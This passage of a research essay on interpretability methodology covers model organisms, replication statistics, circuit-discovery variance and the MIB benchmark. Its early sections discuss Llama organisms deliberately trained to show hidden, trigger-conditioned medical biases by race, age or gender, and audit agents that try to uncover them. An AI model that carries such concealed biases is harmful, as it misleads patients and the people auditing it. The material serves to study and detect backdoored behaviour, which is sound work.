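The correlations don't prove that damage is the cause, because with 19 organisms spread over three quirks, some of the relationship could come from the quirks themselves. The submarine quirk needed far less DPO training than the cake quirk (368 examples compared with 2,688 without mixed data), and it was also much easier to read with the logit lens. Less training would probably do less damage, so organisms with less damage could be easier to read even if damage had no effect on the tool.

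General ability can't be the whole explanation either. Integrated DPO mostly repeats the model's normal training, so it should do little damage, yet its organisms were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. How the quirk was trained into the model seems to matter separately from the model's general ability.

### Merging back toward the base model

Wang and colleagues recommend repairing an organism after training by averaging its weights with those of its base model:

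W = (1 − q) × W_base + q × W_trained

The value q sets how far the weights move from the base model, at q = 0, to the trained organism, at q = 1. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.70 in the organism, setting q to 0.8 gives 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.66. For an organism trained with LoRA, interpolating only requires multiplying the added weights' contribution by q. A researcher can try several values of q without further training.

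The method is useful only if the damage fades before the trait does. Wang and colleagues tested this on organisms they made from Llama 3.1 8B. Each organism had learned one of three biases in answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The training data also included questions without the trigger, so that the organisms would show the bias only when the trigger was present.

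In one organism with the age bias, the bias appeared in answers to about 75% of relevant questions whether q was 1 or 0.8. Its frequency fell below the researchers' minimum only when q was 0.6 or lower. As q decreased, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to as much as 0.97 of the base model's, and the naturalness score for reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1. Merged organisms had the best combined scores for all three biases.

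DPO also damaged these organisms less than ordinary fine-tuning did, especially their medical accuracy. But mixing in chat data made their written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the base model, so the organisms had evidently copied the dataset's formatting.

Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. Their advice seems to conflict with that of Minder and colleagues because the two groups had different problems. Minder and colleagues' false-fact organisms had obvious traces in their activations, which mixing in ordinary web text could remove. Wang and colleagues' medical organisms had almost no traces even without mixing, with naturalness scores of at least 0.989, so chat data could only add a new style. It makes sense to measure the trace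 first and mix in data only if the trace needs reducing.

### Do sounder organisms give different audit results?

Wang and colleagues also had an agent investigate 163 of the medical organisms, all of which showed their bias often enough. The agent could question an organism and read its reasoning, and in some runs it also had a white-box tool. All three white-box tools (honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and SAEs) helped with the race bias, but honesty steering made the results worse for the age bias. When the agent had no white-box tool, its success depended largely on how often the organism mentioned the bias in its reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

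The link between an organism's condition and what the tools found varied by bias. Among race-bias organisms, better medical accuracy went with more revealing Jacobian lens results (correlation 0.49). In one example, the lens showed words such as "minimal" next to the mention of an Asian patient in the more accurate organism, but only the patient's race in the less accurate one. Among gender-bias organisms, better chat quality went with less revealing results (correlation −0.40).

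A researcher therefore can't correct a tool's score for damage by adding a fixed amount, so it is safer to avoid comparing organisms in very different condition. If the logit lens finds a trait in a Llama organism but not in a Qwen organism made with the same recipe, the researcher should check that both organisms show the trait equally often and have lost similar amounts of general ability before concluding that the tool doesn't work on Qwen. If the Qwen organism is in worse condition, the researcher can quickly test whether damage was hiding the trait by merging the organism partway back toward the original model and running the tool again.

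Both Arcadia Alignment and Wang and colleagues warn that developers could train organisms to score well on the criteria without making them more realistic in other ways. Using several recipes to train organisms with the same trait provides some protection, because a tool that succeeds on all of these organisms is less likely to depend on a side effect of one recipe.

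## How many models, seeds and prompts a replication needs

Repeating an experiment with more recipes, seeds or models helps only if they represent the population that the claim is about. For a claim about GPT-2 small, that population is all the prompts that people might give the model. Researchers can check a claim about language models in general only by testing more models.

### Why a thousand prompts are still one model

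Suppose that researchers measure an effect in M independent models, with P prompts for each. The uncertainty in the average effect is roughly:

standard error = √(variance between models / M + variance between prompts / (M × P))

In an invented example, an effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 between models and 0.3 between prompts. With 1,000 prompts on one model, the standard error of the average effect across models is √(0.01 + 0.09/1,000), or about 0.10. A million prompts would barely reduce it, because extra prompts only make the estimate for that one model more precise. With 100 prompts on each of ten models, the standard error falls to about 0.03. Using several models also makes it possible to estimate how much the effect varies between them.

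A replication also needs several prompt templates, because even a thousand sentences built from one template test only one wording. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of a set of subject–verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Claims about SAE latents likewise need several SAE seeds, and claims about a recipe for model organisms need several training runs, as in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

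### What six successes establish

As an illustration, suppose that a finding holds in all six models that a team tests, and that the team drew them independently from the population it wants to describe. If the finding fails in a share p of that population, the chance of six successes is (1 − p)⁶. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

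Six successes can't rule out that the finding fails in as many as 39% of models, though the true failure rate may well be much lower.

| Independent models, all successes | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single failure among the six would raise the bound to 58%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because researchers don't draw models at random and, as Trott points out, have no representative sample to use instead. Few teams can test 29 models, so it is often more sensible to narrow the claim, for example to chat models with under 10 billion parameters from four named families. Some claims also need far less evidence. Finding a circuit in one other model is enough to show that it isn't unique to GPT-2 small, and a sound failure to replicate it in any one model rules out universality.

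### Models from the same family

Models in one family usually share a design and much of their training data, so a second model from the family adds less information than a model from a new one. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much less:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and r is the correlation between results from the same family. Suppose the six models come from three families, two from each, and r is 0.6. They then count as 6/1.6, or 3.75, independent models. Using 3.75 instead of 6 in the earlier calculation raises the bound on the failure rate from 39% to about 55%.

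With the same correlation of 0.6, nine seeds of one model count as only 1.6 independent models, and no number of seeds can count as more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Extra seeds are the right way to test whether a result was an accident of one training run, but they can't replace models from other families when the claim is about language models in general.

The value of 0.6 is invented, and the real correlation probably differs between findings. Estimating it requires several model families with at least two models each. Even different families aren't fully independent, because developers train on much of the same web text and sometimes on the output of one another's models.

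### Reporting the best of several layers

Researchers often try a tool at several layers and report the best result. As an illustration, suppose that there is nothing to find, but that the tool has a 5% chance of a false positive at each of three independent layers. The chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

With ten layers, the rate would be 40%. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the real rate for three layers is probably between 5% and 14%.

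A team can still search every layer of a second model, but it has to run the same search on the control. If the control uses shuffled labels, for instance, the team should also take the best layer from each shuffled run.

### Equally accurate models with different circuits

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much models can differ when they perform a task equally well. It compares six models with GPT-2 small's architecture on the indirect-object task. One is OpenAI's original, and the other five come from a Stanford project that trained them with the same recipe and changed only the seed.

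The experiment used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Each pair of prompts differed only in which name occurred twice, so the right answer was Mary for one prompt and John for the other. At the last token of one prompt, the researchers replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads with those from the other prompt. The intervention succeeded if the model then ranked the other prompt's answer above the original one. Circuit size was the number of heads in the smallest set whose success rate exceeded a threshold.

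The researchers tried every subset of each model's 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. For the 90% threshold, they also checked each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them. The last column applies a 95% threshold to the published success rates.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Success of best two heads | Success of best three heads | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
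|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

OpenAI's model needs three heads at the 90% threshold and the others need two, but this difference isn't purely an effect of the seed, because OpenAI used different training data. The five siblings differ from one another only at the 95% threshold, and even that difference may not last. In one sibling, the number of heads needed at 95% went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

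The exact counts depend on the threshold. At 91% instead of 90%, OpenAI's model would need four heads, and two of the siblings would need three. The difference between OpenAI's model and the siblings is more robust. Based on the published rates, OpenAI's model needs three heads and the siblings need two at any threshold from 50% to 90%.

This result is good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine how many heads carry the answer, but weak evidence that the models follow different procedures, despite the paper's title. The rest of the model runs normally during the intervention, so the two or three heads aren't the whole circuit. The three heads in OpenAI's model are in layers 7 and 8, the same layers as the S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. Three heads in one model could carry the same information as two heads in another.

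He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate. At the 90% threshold, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. A team that picked three of these networks at random would have a 24% chance of getting only networks that needed three units, and might conclude that the number is the same for every network. With six networks, the chance that all of them needed three would be under 5%.

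### The cost of a claim near the threshold

The same paper works out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim such as "two heads are enough at 90%". A certificate, in its terms, is a rule for deciding when to stop an experiment and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the chance of asserting it must stay below a chosen limit, here 5%, however long the experiment runs. Close to the threshold, the cost follows an inverse-square law:

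interventions needed ∝ 1 / (success rate − threshold)²

In one recurrent network, halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold from 2 percentage points to 1 nearly quadrupled the median number of interventions needed, from 5,810 to 22,500. Among the language models, certifying that two heads were enough took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair was 7.5 points above the threshold, and 72,728 for seed 343, where the gap was about half a point. Because the number of interventions depends on the gap in success rate, a claim about the number of heads can take many interventions to establish even when it is true by a margin of a whole head.

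A more common approach is to score every candidate set on a fixed batch of prompts and accept any that passes. When every set's true score was at least half a point below the threshold, this approach wrongly accepted a set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Such errors are likely because the gap is narrow and testing many sets raises the chance that one passes by luck. The certificates produced no wrong acceptances in 3,600 trials.

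Showing that no pair of heads works takes many more interventions than showing that some pair does, because it requires ruling out every pair. In larger chat models, that took between about 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model and task.

He and colleagues tested seven of these chat models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and recorded each claim and its expected cost before starting. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and 89% of the costs fell within the predicted range. However, they chose the claims after a pilot study had found sets of heads that passed, so the result shows that the pilot findings held up on new prompts, not that most claims about circuits are true.

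The audits also found differences among three Qwen2.5 models that all recalled countries' capitals almost perfectly. At the 90% threshold, the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters each needed exactly three heads, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two. A certificate for one model therefore doesn't cover other models, even in the same family.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

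The circuit a researcher finds also depends on which prompts they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with bootstrapping. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats, then found a circuit for each with EAP-IG and compared the circuits' edges. They tested GPT-2 small and the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the indirect-object, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks.

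| Change to the prompts | Average edge overlap | Prompts on which the circuit's output differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

Rewording looks less disruptive than resampling, but the comparison isn't fair because the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement.

The instability begins with individual edges, whose effects vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was about half the average effect. With edge attribution patching, the faster approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Even a modest error in the average can change which edges near the cut-off are included in the circuit.

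The method's settings also affected which circuits it found. In the chat version of Llama, two variants of the method produced indirect-object circuits that had little in common with the typical one. But these circuits contained only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Replacing just one edge in a seven-edge circuit reduces the overlap to 0.75. Some of the reported instability is therefore among circuits too small to do the task, and it may overstate the instability of larger, more faithful circuits.

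Better tools can remove some of the variation between circuits found with different prompts. Wu and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combines gradients and activations. Suppose that the gradient is 1 in the first half of the path between two prompts and 5 in the second, while an activation changes by 3 in the first half and by 1 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 4 × 3 = 12. The new method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each half by the gradient in that half and adds the results, which gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8. CEAP's circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, but the differences between templates remained.

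Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. This is a reasonable test for a claim about particular edges, but too strict for a claim about a mechanism. The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B would fail it, even though each worked on the others' data.

### Designs that can fail

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, took several good precautions against mistaking a chance result for a success. They looked for circuits that make a model expect a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". They used GPT-2 small and one model with 3 to 4 billion parameters from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

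The circuit chosen for each model was the smallest one found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. Setting a numerical criterion like this is better than deciding afterwards what counts as success, but it needs a limit on circuit size, because otherwise a circuit can be enlarged until it passes. Qwen needed 1.74% of its edges and the other models needed 7–13%, so three of the four would have failed with a limit of 5%. A team should also decide in advance how many models have to pass. Even if all four pass, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 53%.

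The researchers used 500 pairs of prompts per model to find the circuit and kept the rest to test it. Repeating the search with three different samples gave circuits with overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0, much higher than Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap average with the same algorithm. But all the prompts in the main test used the same template, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the model already succeeded, about 45–50%. The circuits' results on related tasks were uneven. Held-out prompts are a stronger test if they include new templates as well as new words.

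Random edges are a weak control. Circuits made of them had a faithfulness 86 to 94 percentage points lower than the real circuits. The most important components in the real circuits were mostly MLPs, so the unrelated-task baseline that Li and Subramani used would be a more demanding control.

A team should also choose its tool's settings before running it on the test models. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which introduces a method for finding circuits, made one of its main choices using GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. It then ran the method once, without further tuning, on 12 combinations of model and task. If a setting has to vary between models, as steering strength does, the team can decide in advance on a rule for choosing it.

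### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, builds some of these precautions into a public competition. It has two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a model represents a particular variable. The circuit track uses the indirect-object task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Its four main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and it pairs a model with a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate on it.

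MIB supplies the corrupted prompts, so teams can't choose ones that favour their method. It also has a private test set, which for the indirect-object task contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

Each entry in the circuit track provides nine circuits, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and MIB summarises their faithfulness with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so a lower CMD is better. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 raises CPR more than one with 0.5, although both are equally far from the full model's behaviour. In *Slaying the Hydra*, a rival method had the higher CPR, mostly because its faithfulness exceeded 1, while the new method did far better on CMD. A team that picked its score after seeing the results could have concluded that either method was better.

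*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on MIB. Four teams submitted ten methods, eight of them for circuits. One method, which traces whole paths through a model, had an excellent CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. On the same task in Qwen2.5, it scored 0.57, much closer to the random baseline of 0.72, while two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.01 and 0.02. Testing the path method only on GPT-2 small would not have revealed the poor result in Qwen2.5. Several other entries covered only the two smallest models.

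The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026. However, *Slaying the Hydra* used the public test data, which offers less protection than the private set. MIB also hides its prompts but not its four models, so a team can tune its method to the models used for scoring. A good score also doesn't show that anyone has explained the circuit correctly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB tests only whether a method finds the right location, and proposes a separate benchmark for explanations.

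A leaderboard leaves out failures that teams choose not to submit. He et al. avoided this problem in their audits of chat models by reporting the outcome of every claim they had registered. Without that practice, even well-designed replications can mislead. If 20 teams test a false finding with a 5% false-positive rate, on average one will appear to replicate it. If only that team publishes, readers will find one success and no failures.
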